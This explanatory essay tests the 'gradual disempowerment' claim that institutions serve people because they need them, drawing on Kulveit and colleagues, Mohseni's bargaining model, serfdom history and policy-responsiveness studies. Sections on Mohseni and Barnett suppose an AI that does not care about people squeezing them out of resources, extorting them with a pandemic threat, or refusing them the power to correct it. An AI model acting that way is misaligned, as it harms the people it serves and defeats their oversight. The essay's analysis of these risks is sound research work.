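# Do institutions serve people because they need them? Human participation as a source of institutional alignment

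## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

Institutional alignment is the degree to which an economy, a state or a culture produces what the people living under it want. The usual explanations are elections, courts, moral conviction and competition between firms. Another is that institutions serve people mainly because institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, treasuries need taxpayers and armies need soldiers, so whoever is in charge has to keep these people alive, able and at least partly willing to take part. On this view, good treatment depends on institutions needing people, which has been true for so long that few people notice it.

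The supply of coffee shows how this can work without anyone intending it. A person in a large city who wants a cup can usually buy one within a few minutes' walk. Growers, shippers, roasters and café staff all work to supply it, though hardly any of them know the drinker. They do it because the drinker pays, and most drinkers can pay because somebody wants their work. If those drinkers lost their wages, they would want coffee as much as before, but the coffee trade would have no commercial reason to supply them.

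The claim became prominent in January 2025 through *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in them, with no sudden takeover. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), followed in July, and by October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). The forecast about AI depends on a claim about the past and present, that institutions have kept serving people because they need them. Historians and social scientists can examine that claim without settling anything about AI.

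### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned. They broadly reward and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
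3. If a system comes to rely less on human labor and thought, people lose some of their ability to align it by either route, and its results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did and push the outcomes further off course.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies can turn economic power into influence over policy, and favorable policy gives them more economic power, so misalignment in one system can worsen it in the next.
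6. Growing misalignment across several systems at once would probably leave humans disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive.

The opening premise is generous, and many people would dispute it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, defends it by noting that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived over the long run, despite wars and pollution.

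The argument depends mainly on step 3, which has to show that alignment would begin to fail at all. Step 4 raises a worry that applies to any powerful tool, and steps 5 and 6 describe how a loss of alignment spreads once it has begun. Step 3 relies on the distinction in step 2 between explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment is maintained by people deliberately steering an institution, such as by voting, boycotting or suing. Implicit alignment arises because an institution cannot function without people's work, money or consent. Kulveit and colleagues class consumer choice as explicit, along with voting. Ordinary shopping doesn't fit well in that category, since a person who buys coffee wants coffee and is not trying to steer the coffee trade. It is clearer to call a boycott explicit and a shop's everyday dependence on its customers' money implicit.

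Step 3 also makes the more surprising claim that explicit alignment would weaken. Replacing workers with machines doesn't repeal the right to vote, but the argument is that deliberate steering gets part of its force from institutions' need for people. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to secure representation for its citizens. Those citizens might keep their elections for a while, but their government would have less to lose by ignoring those elections or making them meaningless. Whether voting depends on need in this way is one of the central questions of the subject.

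### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that institutions serve us because they need us may mean one of three things. The sole-support version holds that human participation is the only thing keeping institutions aligned. The main-support version accepts that law, elections or conscience help, but holds that participation contributes the most or that the others depend on it. The partial-support version holds that participation is one support among several, and leaves open whether the others would be enough without it.

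Kulveit and colleagues make the claim at different strengths. The strongest version is in their executive summary, where they write that alignment "has been stable only because of the necessity of human participation". In the body of the paper, they describe "effectively two ways" in which systems stay aligned, only one of which is reliance on people. In the abstract of the conference version, they make the weaker claim that implicit alignment will "often arise from" such reliance.

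These passages are better reconciled by emphasizing the word "stable". On this reading, moral conviction or a good constitution might align a state for some time, but only need keeps it aligned through changes in its rulers and fortunes. This is a substantial claim, and a few good years in a country that does not need its people would not refute it. Counting voting and shopping as kinds of participation would also let the summary cover both routes, but it would make the sole-support version nearly empty, because almost anything people do to influence an institution would count in its favor.

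Other writers mostly hold the main-support version. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, democracy's implicit social contract "may stop working". The 80,000 Hours profile, which restates the six claims in plain language, gives the partial-support version, in which alignment is "maintained by multiple factors", including voting systems, consumer demand and reliance on human labor and thinking.

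The choice between these versions affects what could protect people if institutions stopped needing them. If participation is the sole support, people are protected in the long run only while they remain necessary. If it is one support among several, a society could make up for its loss by strengthening courts, elections or public ownership. The versions also differ in how easily evidence could disprove them. One lasting case of institutions serving people well when nobody needed those people would disprove the sole-support version but not the partial-support version, which makes the partial-support version the safest of the three to assert and the least informative.

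### Competition between states

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six authors, applied the claim to history in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026. He said that Western states had treated their people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us", and that freedom, private property and self-determination had been the most effective way to produce growth. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized this in his introduction as the view that democracy resulted from competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment.

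The mechanism is selection among countries, which compete in war and trade. Countries that educated their people and left them free to work, invent and own property became richer and fielded better armies, and their rivals had to copy them or fall behind. Duvenaud gives the example of Prussia in the 1700s, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Armies of musketeers were beating the older mix of knights and poorly armed peasants, and a musket army needed many soldiers with some schooling. The Prussian elite did not want a more capable populace, but competition forced them to accept one.

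This explanation doesn't require anyone to bargain or any ruler to understand why generosity is useful, unlike the simpler one in which workers or taxpayers win concessions by threatening to withhold something. It also makes the thesis depend on rivalry, so a state without serious competitors could neglect its people and suffer little for it.

The Prussian case supports only part of the thesis. It concerns schooling, and Prussia remained a monarchy throughout that century and long afterwards. Competition may explain why rulers invested in their subjects, but not why they shared power with them. Duvenaud does not rely on competition alone. He credits political liberalism partly to Europe's religious wars, which were so destructive that people learned to let their neighbors worship as they chose, and he calls the resulting norms a fragile accomplishment.

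Duvenaud says, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", and gives the example that even the government of North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers. On this account, need guarantees people only a low minimum standard of treatment. North Korea's rulers need their population about as much as any rulers do, so need alone cannot explain the difference between life there and life in a liberal democracy. The competition thesis can explain some of that difference if the kind of contribution matters, since it is much harder to force someone to invent or to run a business well than to force them to dig. Wiblin similarly suggests that office and knowledge work, which require education, gave democracy an extra push after the Industrial Revolution.

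Duvenaud also gives two present-day examples from Canada. He thinks that health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the government ended them because the economy needed people out and working. Voters' fatigue with the lockdowns would explain that equally well. His second example is stronger. During the 2025 forest fires, the province of New Brunswick banned private activity in the woods, even walking, but let industrial activity there continue. The province may have restricted only the activity it could do without economically, although officials may also have thought trained crews less likely than hikers to start a fire.

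Duvenaud called the history of democracy's origin "maybe evidence that the same thing can happen in reverse". He suggested that if machines did the producing and the fighting, countries that gave their citizens a real say might be at a disadvantage, and a government facing millions of unemployed full-time activists might feel compelled to restrict protest. Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force this, and said a country like Britain would be unlikely to cancel elections as soon as its people stopped working. Duvenaud agreed that any decline would be gradual, and that governments might see the danger and coordinate in time. His inference also has a gap, because the conditions that created an institution may not be what sustains it now, and people who have lived under democracy for generations may defend it for reasons that had little to do with its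 spread.

### Channels, leverage and power

A channel is one route by which an institution's need for people makes it serve them. Six of them cover most of the argument.

| Channel | What people supply | How the need could lead to better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Labor and skill | Employers pay and train workers who could otherwise leave |
| Taxes | Public revenue | Governments protect and consult the people whose earnings they tax |
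| Armed and administrative service | Soldiers, police and officials | Rulers avoid giving orders that these people would refuse |
| Spending | Sales | Firms make what people are willing to buy |
| Culture | Creators, audiences and people who pass on customs | Works and customs that people reject die out |
| Votes | Majorities | Politicians adopt policies that voters prefer |

An institution's need for people gives them influence only when they have leverage, which is the ability to withhold something another party needs, or to harm its interests, without suffering more hardship than they can bear. Many people whose work is indispensable lack leverage because they could not bear the hardship. A laborer whose family would go hungry after three days on strike has little leverage, however badly the employer wants the harvest in. Leverage also shrinks as the other party's need does. In the bargaining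 model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI's gains from trade with humans fall to zero as its dependence on them ends.

Votes differ from the other five channels because a politician needs them only if a constitution makes office depend on them, whereas an army needs soldiers regardless of the law. Political scientists distinguish de jure power, which law or a constitution assigns, from de facto power, which rests on wealth, arms, numbers or organization. Someone can keep legal power after losing actual control. Duvenaud's example is the English monarchy, which once owned everything and ruled absolutely. Its kings became figureheads as the real decisions moved to Parliament and the press. He fears the same will happen to people who legally own a machine economy that they neither run nor understand.

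### Why AI raises the question now

Machines have been replacing human labor for centuries without making people in general dispensable. One reason, according to Amodei, is that a machine usually leaves some of the work to people. If it makes widgets but somebody still has to load the raw material, which takes 1% of the old effort, the same workers can make a hundred times as many widgets and keep their jobs. AI developers, by contrast, look for what each released model still can't do and train the next one to do it. For example, they soon fixed early image generators' habit of drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many users had taken for a permanent limit of the technology.

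AI could also differ from earlier automation in how many human roles it affects. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could still work in a factory, pay taxes, serve as a soldier and buy goods. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive machine alternatives to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, so institutions could come to need people less in several ways at once.

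Economists usually reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, both sides gain when people specialize in what they do least badly, even if AI is better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but doubts that it would help much, because employing people carries costs beyond the wage. He says that firms do not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that adults may one day seem just as troublesome to employ. Amodei makes the same point about transaction costs and adds that wages could be very low even where people still have something to offer. He grants that some industries will adopt AI slowly and that some jobs may call for a human touch, but he expects slow adoption only to delay the problem.

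### Testing the claim one channel at a time

No one has yet seen a large society whose institutions could do without people altogether. Kulveit and colleagues give this as the reason implicit alignment is so easy to overlook, and it is also the main obstacle to testing their claim. But individual channels of participation have often been missing. Some governments get their money from oil and hardly tax their citizens' work, some rulers have hired foreign soldiers, and large groups of people have lived without the vote. Researchers can therefore test the claim by finding cases where one channel is missing and checking whether institutions still serve the people concerned.

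If people without a channel still fare well, they did not need that channel, but another may have taken its place. A citizen who pays no tax, for example, may still be a soldier or a voter. If they fare badly, something other than the missing channel may be the cause. Duvenaud's comparison of two oil producers shows this difficulty. He says that Saudi Arabia's government gives well-connected subjects comfortable posts and very little room to act politically, while Norway's strong democratic government was able to commit itself to sharing the wealth. Both countries had oil, so the difference must lie at least partly in the institutions that received the money.

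Laws and habits can outlast the need that produced them, so good treatment that continues for five years after a channel closes is only weak evidence against the claim. If it continues for several generations, and no other channel has taken over, that is strong evidence against the sole-support version.

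## How being needed becomes bargaining power

Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers for most of their income, but this did not make them treat the workers well. Needing people leads an institution to treat them well only if they can withhold what it needs, act together so that nobody undercuts them, and withstand the consequences of refusing.

Employers who rely on force undermine all of these conditions. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) lists some of their methods: guards who stop workers from escaping, confiscation of identity papers, courts that favor employers, and armed strikebreakers. According to the paper, the threat of force lay behind most labor transactions for most of human history. At least 27.6 million people were still in forced labor in 2021, according to an International Labour Organization estimate cited in *Contagious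 coercion* (Raster, 2023).

### How much a needed party can ask for

Aydin Mohseni's bargaining model, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quantifies the difference between being needed and being protected. Humanity and an AI divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share x and the AI keeping the rest. The AI has its own goal and, to begin with, no concern for people, so it gives up resources only when it gets something back. Mohseni asks when a deal can leave people better off than they were before AI existed.

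In the model, people's well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are. Well-being rises steeply while x is small and then levels off. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their well-being was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, they need only a fifth of the resources to reach that level again, since sx is still 1. The figures below count the pre-AI level as 100.

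The AI's output depends partly on the share that sustains human work by keeping workers, institutions and infrastructure going. In this example that share is 0.1. Output also depends on the AI's independence, θ, the fraction of its productivity it keeps if people stop contributing. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses nothing when they leave.

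Suppose the AI could produce 100 units of whatever it pursues if it had all the resources and full human help. At θ = 0.5 it would produce 50 without people, so it would gain from a deal that gave people their fifth and left it with 80. At θ = 0.85 it would produce 85 without people, so it would turn down the same deal.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output without people | Largest share it would give up | People's well-being at that share (before AI = 100) |
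|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 95 | No deal | Whatever they keep without one |

Exchange can protect people only while θ is below 1 minus the larger of two shares: the share that restores their old position and the share that sustains their work. Here the limit is 0.8. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the AI still needs people and pays them to work, but it can't profitably pay them enough to keep them as well off as before.

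The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with people's help and without it. Competition between AIs doesn't change the limit either. At θ = 0.85, rival AIs bidding for human help would raise people's share to at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 that people need.

The table gives the most people could get, and they may get much less. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it has left if the two sides don't agree. For people this can be well below their position before AI, because they may lose a fight, or the AI may outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni writes δ for the fraction of their old well-being they would lose.

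If δ is 0.5, people who refuse a deal see their well-being fall from 100 to 50. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then give them just the share that sustains their work, which leaves them at 62, even at θ = 0, where the AI can produce nothing without them. If refusing lowered their well-being by only a fifth, they could hold out for 80. Savings or a secure income would also help, because people would lose less by refusing.

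Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that would benefit both sides was available in 62% of them, but when the AI had no concern for people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show that a party whose contribution is worth high pay may still not receive it.

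### When people can only impose costs

At θ = 1 people have nothing to sell, and any resources they keep are a loss to an AI that does not care about them. Their only remaining leverage is the harm they could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni writes this harm as γ, a fraction of what the AI could produce at full capacity. People can stay above their old position only if γ exceeds the share they need, so in this example they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

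Suppose people could do 30 units of damage in a conflict with an AI. If the AI had a capacity of 100, it would keep 70 by fighting and 80 by conceding a fifth, so it would concede. If its capacity grew to 1,000 and people could still do only 30 units of damage, it would keep 970 by fighting and 800 by conceding. The threat that had protected people would then be too small to make the AI concede a fifth.

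The two kinds of leverage add up. At θ = 0.9, human help is worth a tenth of the AI's output, which is too little by itself to make an acceptable deal possible. If people could also destroy 15% of the AI's capacity, the combined 25% would be enough. Mohseni does not count peace as mutual benefit if it rests on threats alone, since the AI would do better if there were no people.

The model does not prove that people will lose their leverage, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend less on people and that the harm people can do will shrink relative to what the AI produces. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, as some economists expect, AI may continue to depend on people.

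Without leverage, people depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives their well-being a weight of α in the AI's aims and the AI's own goal a weight of 1 − α. At θ = 1, for people to get the fifth they need, α must be at least 0.24 when the AI's capacity is 1, and about 0.97 when it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units of measurement. The upward trend depends on the AI's goal being insatiable, which makes extra resources ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. If its wants level off, a moderate α is enough.

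### Who holds the leverage

Humanity bargains as many parties rather than one, which can greatly weaken its position. Suppose an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups. Each group would rather accept a lower price than lose the sale, so they undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal (its disagreement point). According to Mohseni, this happens however much the AI depends on the input. The groups can avoid it by forming a coalition that sells jointly, so the ability to act together matters as much as being needed.

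Some groups already have this advantage because they control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its old position without any care from the AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The example assumes, without establishing, that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives them the same bargaining power as the elite and as much to lose from conflict, they need no care at θ = 0.5.

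If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the stronger party is the people who control it rather than the AI itself, and α is how much they care about everyone else. If the stronger party were a government, θ would be how well it could run the country without most citizens' work, δ what citizens would lose by refusing to cooperate, and γ how much damage they could do through strikes or unrest. A company that owned most of an automated economy would be in a similar position toward its former employees.

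This human version may be somewhat less bleak in one respect, because a person's own wants are probably easier to satisfy than an open-ended machine goal. A modest amount of goodwill could therefore go further. But rulers and companies compete with one another, and a ruler in an arms race can always use more resources.

Mohseni also replies to people who expect law to protect the weaker side. In the model, a law protects them only while what the stronger party would lose by breaking it is large compared with what it could gain. Without human leverage behind it, a law needs an enforcer to make it binding, and people then depend on what the enforcer wants. Terms agreed early are worth more than terms agreed late, because a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain unless something will bind it later.

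### Scarce labor and serfdom in Russia

The history of coerced labor tests the model's claim that need protects people only when they can refuse. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in a journal in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*), the economist Evsey Domar argued that a scarcity of workers could leave them worse off. If need alone were enough to protect workers, they should have done best when they were scarcest.

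Domar argued that where anyone can farm free land, a peasant can keep everything he produces. A landlord who wants to hire him has to offer about as much, which leaves the landlord nothing. Domar concluded that a country could have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. If a government wants to support a landowning class where land is plentiful, it has to stop peasants from moving.

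The Russian state did this in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. It was fighting long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. Tax revenue could not pay for its army, so it gave soldiers land for peasants to work. From 1552 the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and peasants left the central districts in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and magnates often outbid the soldiers.

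For a while, Russian peasants had leverage because they could leave one landlord for another. The soldiers wanted the state to end this competition for peasants, and it gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. Domar writes that the peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Landlords could then take most of what serfs produced above subsistence. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power pays only the share that sustains human work.

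Domar did not think scarcity alone would produce serfdom. In the American North, plentiful land led to family farms because no government tied farmers to an employer. He admitted that his theory was weaker because it could not explain the government's choice.

### Why scarcity freed some workers and bound others

The Black Death was the hardest case for Domar's hypothesis. It killed a large part of Europe's population between 1346 and 1353 and made labor scarce across the continent, yet in England serfdom declined and wages rose. Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom had not come back there. He suggested that the plague had struck estates unevenly, so landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates and would not unite behind a ban on movement. He also considered whether a shift to sheep farming had reduced the need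 for workers, but English wool exports fell by 27% between 1350 and 1400.

Other historians thought the labor shortage had helped western serfs by giving them somewhere else to go, such as vacant farms and town workshops. But in much of Eastern Europe, serfdom grew harsher in the following centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued that a shortage that came before both freedom and bondage could not explain either, and that the outcome depended on the struggle between classes.

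Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a model to reconcile these cases. In it, an employer decides how much to spend on coercion and, at the same time, what terms to offer a worker. A worker who refuses gets what he could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer can do to him as he leaves. Coercion therefore makes refusing worse for the worker, so the employer can pay him less.

Their model also explains why valuable workers may suffer more coercion. An employer who wants hard work pays a reward when the work succeeds, and someone who works harder succeeds more often. Coercion reduces each reward, so it saves the employer the most money on the workers whose effort he most wants. A coerced worker is therefore worse off under a more productive employer, whereas a free worker usually gains from one.

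Labor scarcity has two opposite effects in this model. It makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, and less profitable by raising what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a plague raises the value of a serf's yearly output by 10 silver coins. His lord has reason to coerce him more if the serf's possible earnings in a town rise by only 4, but less if they rise by 15. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western Europe was closer to the second case. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers wanted its grain, so landlords there had more to gain from coercion.

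This account fits the broad history, but it was partly designed to fit it. Local evidence is a better test because it compares places under the same laws. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) used 1757 records of serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. An earlier version by Klein and Ogilvie gives the number as 11,349. Villages with more land per worker did more forced labor for their landlords. The effect was modest for human labor alone and much larger when the measure included the draft animals that serfs had to bring.

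Bohemian landlords had removed each of the conditions for leverage. A serf needed his lord's consent to leave, even for another village on the same estate. Villagers reported people who left illegally because those who stayed had to take over their duties. This gave serfs a reason to police one another instead of acting together. Serfs caught leaving could be fined or imprisoned, or have their families punished. Some serfs paid large fees for permission to go, which suggests how much they valued having an outside option.

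Raster provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. He collected thousands of records of what Estonian serfs owed their lords, and used plagues in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12 as sudden shocks to the supply of labor. Deaths varied greatly from place to place, and the variation was unrelated to the local conditions he could measure. On manors that lost more people, landlords demanded more work from the survivors. The increase was larger where serfs had fewer outside options and where landlords faced less competition for labor.

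After Estonia's provinces abolished serfdom between 1816 and 1819, peasants could legally refuse a lord's terms, but most were too poor to do so. They had gained the right to move and to own land, while the Baltic German nobility kept its estates and could still demand labor in return for the use of land. Lords evicted many peasants, and historians generally hold that living standards fell in the following decades.

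Coercion also works better for some kinds of labor than others. As noted earlier, it is harder to force people to invent than to dig. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that make them more productive for their current employer, because he would coerce them more. This may be why forced labor has been common in mines and fields and rarer in work that depends on care and skill.

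### Would a stronger party leave unneeded people alone?

If people's usefulness can be a reason to enslave them, losing it might make them safer. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argues that as people matter less to the economy, it may become easier for AIs to harm them, but it also becomes less important to do so. Hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with the plans of people in modern cities, so city dwellers have no reason to work against them.

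Barnett considers the objection that people might end up like wild animals, which humans kill by clearing forests without meaning to harm them. He thinks people would fare better because they can negotiate, trade and keep agreements. AIs might also develop norms that protect weaker agents, since today's AIs could one day be the weaker ones. People might also enhance their abilities enough to keep up.

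A critic in the same discussion replies that negotiation can amount to extortion. An AI could demand payment for not releasing a pandemic, then later demand more. As the AIs came to have less to lose from war, they would offer people worse terms. Barnett grants that this could happen, but he expects the economy to grow so much that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement.

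Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, they keep their old standard of living even when bargaining fails. The danger comes from an AI that wants the same land, energy and materials as people do, and it could take them without being hostile. Mohseni points to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People may also want the power to correct an AI, and an AI could refuse them that power while being willing to provide enough to live on.

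Domar's account of how serfdom ends gives Barnett some support. As a population grows and land becomes scarce, free workers will accept wages close to subsistence, so landlords no longer gain much by owning workers. The workers become free, Domar writes, "provided they stay poor". This removes the landlords' reason to use force without giving them a new reason to be generous.

In the sixteenth century, English landowners turned cropland that had supported tenant farmers into sheep pasture, which led Thomas More to complain that sheep were devouring men. The landowners did not need to wish their tenants harm to do this, since they only wanted the land.

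## How well institutions serve people who take full part in them

The forecast that AI will make institutions serve people worse assumes that they serve people reasonably well now. Kulveit and colleagues call today's large systems "fairly aligned", but they offer no measure of alignment and do not say how much is enough to count as "fairly aligned". In a footnote they add that these systems do not satisfy people completely or in every instance, and that they are not arguing about whether the systems are just. They also grant that states which depended on people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that dependence still limited how badly states could treat people, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

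Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is "already very weak" in many ways. This is compatible with the premise, because a government can ignore most of what its citizens ask for and still keep them healthy and educated because it needs their work. How people fare should therefore be measured separately from whether policy follows their wishes.

### Longer lives and fewer famines

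Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, according to estimates collected by Our World in Data. The share of children who died before the age of five fell from more than four in ten in 1800 to fewer than four in a hundred by 2023.

Institutions deserve much of the credit, since they built sewers, ran vaccination campaigns and trained nurses. Their reasons are harder to establish. A state that wants workers and soldiers has a reason to keep children alive, but so does a state that fears its voters, and vaccines are cheap enough that even a fairly indifferent government may provide them. Life expectancy in old age is a better test of whether the need for labor matters, because few employers or armies need retired people. A 65-year-old in the United States could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 19.5 in 2023. A need for labor can't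 easily explain that gain, but institutions may need retired people for other reasons, since they vote in large numbers and many have savings.

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that political participation keeps people alive. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. Independent India has had severe droughts, but its elected governments have usually responded with public works that paid people enough to buy food. In China, which had neither competitive elections nor a free press, the famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions.

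Sen argues that rulers do not go hungry themselves, so a famine does them little harm unless they have to face voters and newspapers. A free press also tells the government what is happening. Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist, and by Sen's account the leadership at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

Being needed did not protect people in the Chinese famine, just as it had not protected serfs. The state depended heavily on the peasants who starved, because they grew the grain that fed China's cities. The Communist Party also stayed in power afterwards, so the collapse that Kulveit and colleagues would expect did not follow.

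Sen did not think the victims' own votes were enough to protect them from famine. He noted in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that famines rarely affect more than a tenth of a population, so other voters have to hear about the hunger and care about it. Elections therefore protect a starving minority partly because other people are concerned about it, and not only because the government needs the minority's votes.

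Elections have done less to prevent slow deaths from hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen compared India's ordinary death rate, 12 per 1,000 people a year, with China's, which was 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, India lost more people this way than China had lost in its famine. Critics of Sen also cite deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though people disagree about whether those were famines.

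### Matching opinion surveys to policy

Responsiveness is how much government policy changes when the preferences of a group of citizens change. The most influential study of it, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people at the median income, who represented average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, who represented the economic elite. He and his assistants then searched news reports and government records to see whether the change happened within four years.

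They also recorded which side powerful interest groups took, using *Fortune* magazine's lists of influential lobbies plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. The views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when analyzed separately. When the researchers put all three into one statistical model, the effect of average citizens' views almost disappeared.

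| Whose position varies, with the others held neutral | Chance of adoption when they mostly oppose a change | Chance of adoption when they mostly favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| The affluent | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because more of them were active on each issue. The business groups' positions were slightly negatively correlated with what average citizens wanted.

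Gilens and Page found that average and affluent citizens often want the same policies, so average citizens often get their way without having caused the result. The American system also makes any change difficult. Changes favored by 80% of the public happened only about 43% of the time. Some of what looks like neglect of the public is therefore a bias toward the status quo, which also frustrates the affluent.

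### How often the rich and the middle disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), reanalyzed the same policies by comparing what the majority of each group wanted. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6%). On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be due to chance.

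The rich did better than middle-income people at getting new policies passed. Changes that the rich favored and the middle opposed passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that the middle favored and the rich opposed. Some of the changes the rich won did not serve their financial interests, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which most middle-income respondents opposed. The poor did somewhat worse than either group, largely because the middle and the rich together blocked much of what the poor wanted.

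Enns showed in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that a difference in enthusiasm can also hide agreement. Suppose 52% of middle-income people and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage, while 72% and 60% want more money for schools. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but a politician who listened to only one group, whichever it was, would put schools first. Enns called this coincidental representation. Even among policies where the two groups' support differed by more than ten points, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.68.

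Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that influence over policy differs from agreement with it. He also doubted that policy matched middle-class preferences often enough to satisfy the middle class. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns replied that he had never claimed the middle class was consistently satisfied, and he accepted that representation by coincidence can be troubling. Gilens's distinction matters for the question of participation, since people who get good policies only because the affluent also want them have no protection if the affluent change their minds.

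### A statistical error and what remains

The finding of no influence faced a more serious challenge in May 2026. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at policies on which income groups' support differed by more than ten points, since these seemed to be the clearest contests between them. The views of the affluent, but not those of the poor, predicted what happened to these policies. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, traced this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

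The paradox arises because policies that the affluent like more than the poor do tend to have less support among the poor, but are more likely to pass than other policies with the same level of support. If there are equal numbers of policies in each filled cell of the middle columns, the invented figures below show how combining the two kinds of policy can hide the influence of the poor.

| Support among the poor | Chance of passing if the affluent like the policy more | Chance of passing if the affluent like it less | Chance for all policies together |
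|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | No such policies | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | No such policies | 40% | 40% |

For either kind of policy, a 20-point increase in support among the poor raises its chance of passing by 10 points. But someone who looked only at the final column would conclude that the poor had no influence.

When Enns accounted for the difference between the two kinds of policy, the estimated effect of poor people's support rose from 0.02 to 0.33 on Gilens's scale, and the estimated effect of affluent people's support fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Researchers using the same method had concluded that women's opinions had no effect on American policy, or even a negative one. That is hard to believe, because women make up more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men.

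This does not show that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, he still found an effect for the poor using his corrected method, because the two groups' opinions rise and fall together. He found the same problem when he simulated a government that followed only the poor. He also argues that the results from the 2014 study's model are inconclusive because they depend on an estimate of survey error that nobody can verify.

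He did find that policy follows the public as a whole at least as strongly as it follows business groups. This is weaker evidence of popular influence than it may seem, because the public includes the affluent. Even if politicians listened only to the affluent, overall public opinion would still predict policy fairly well.

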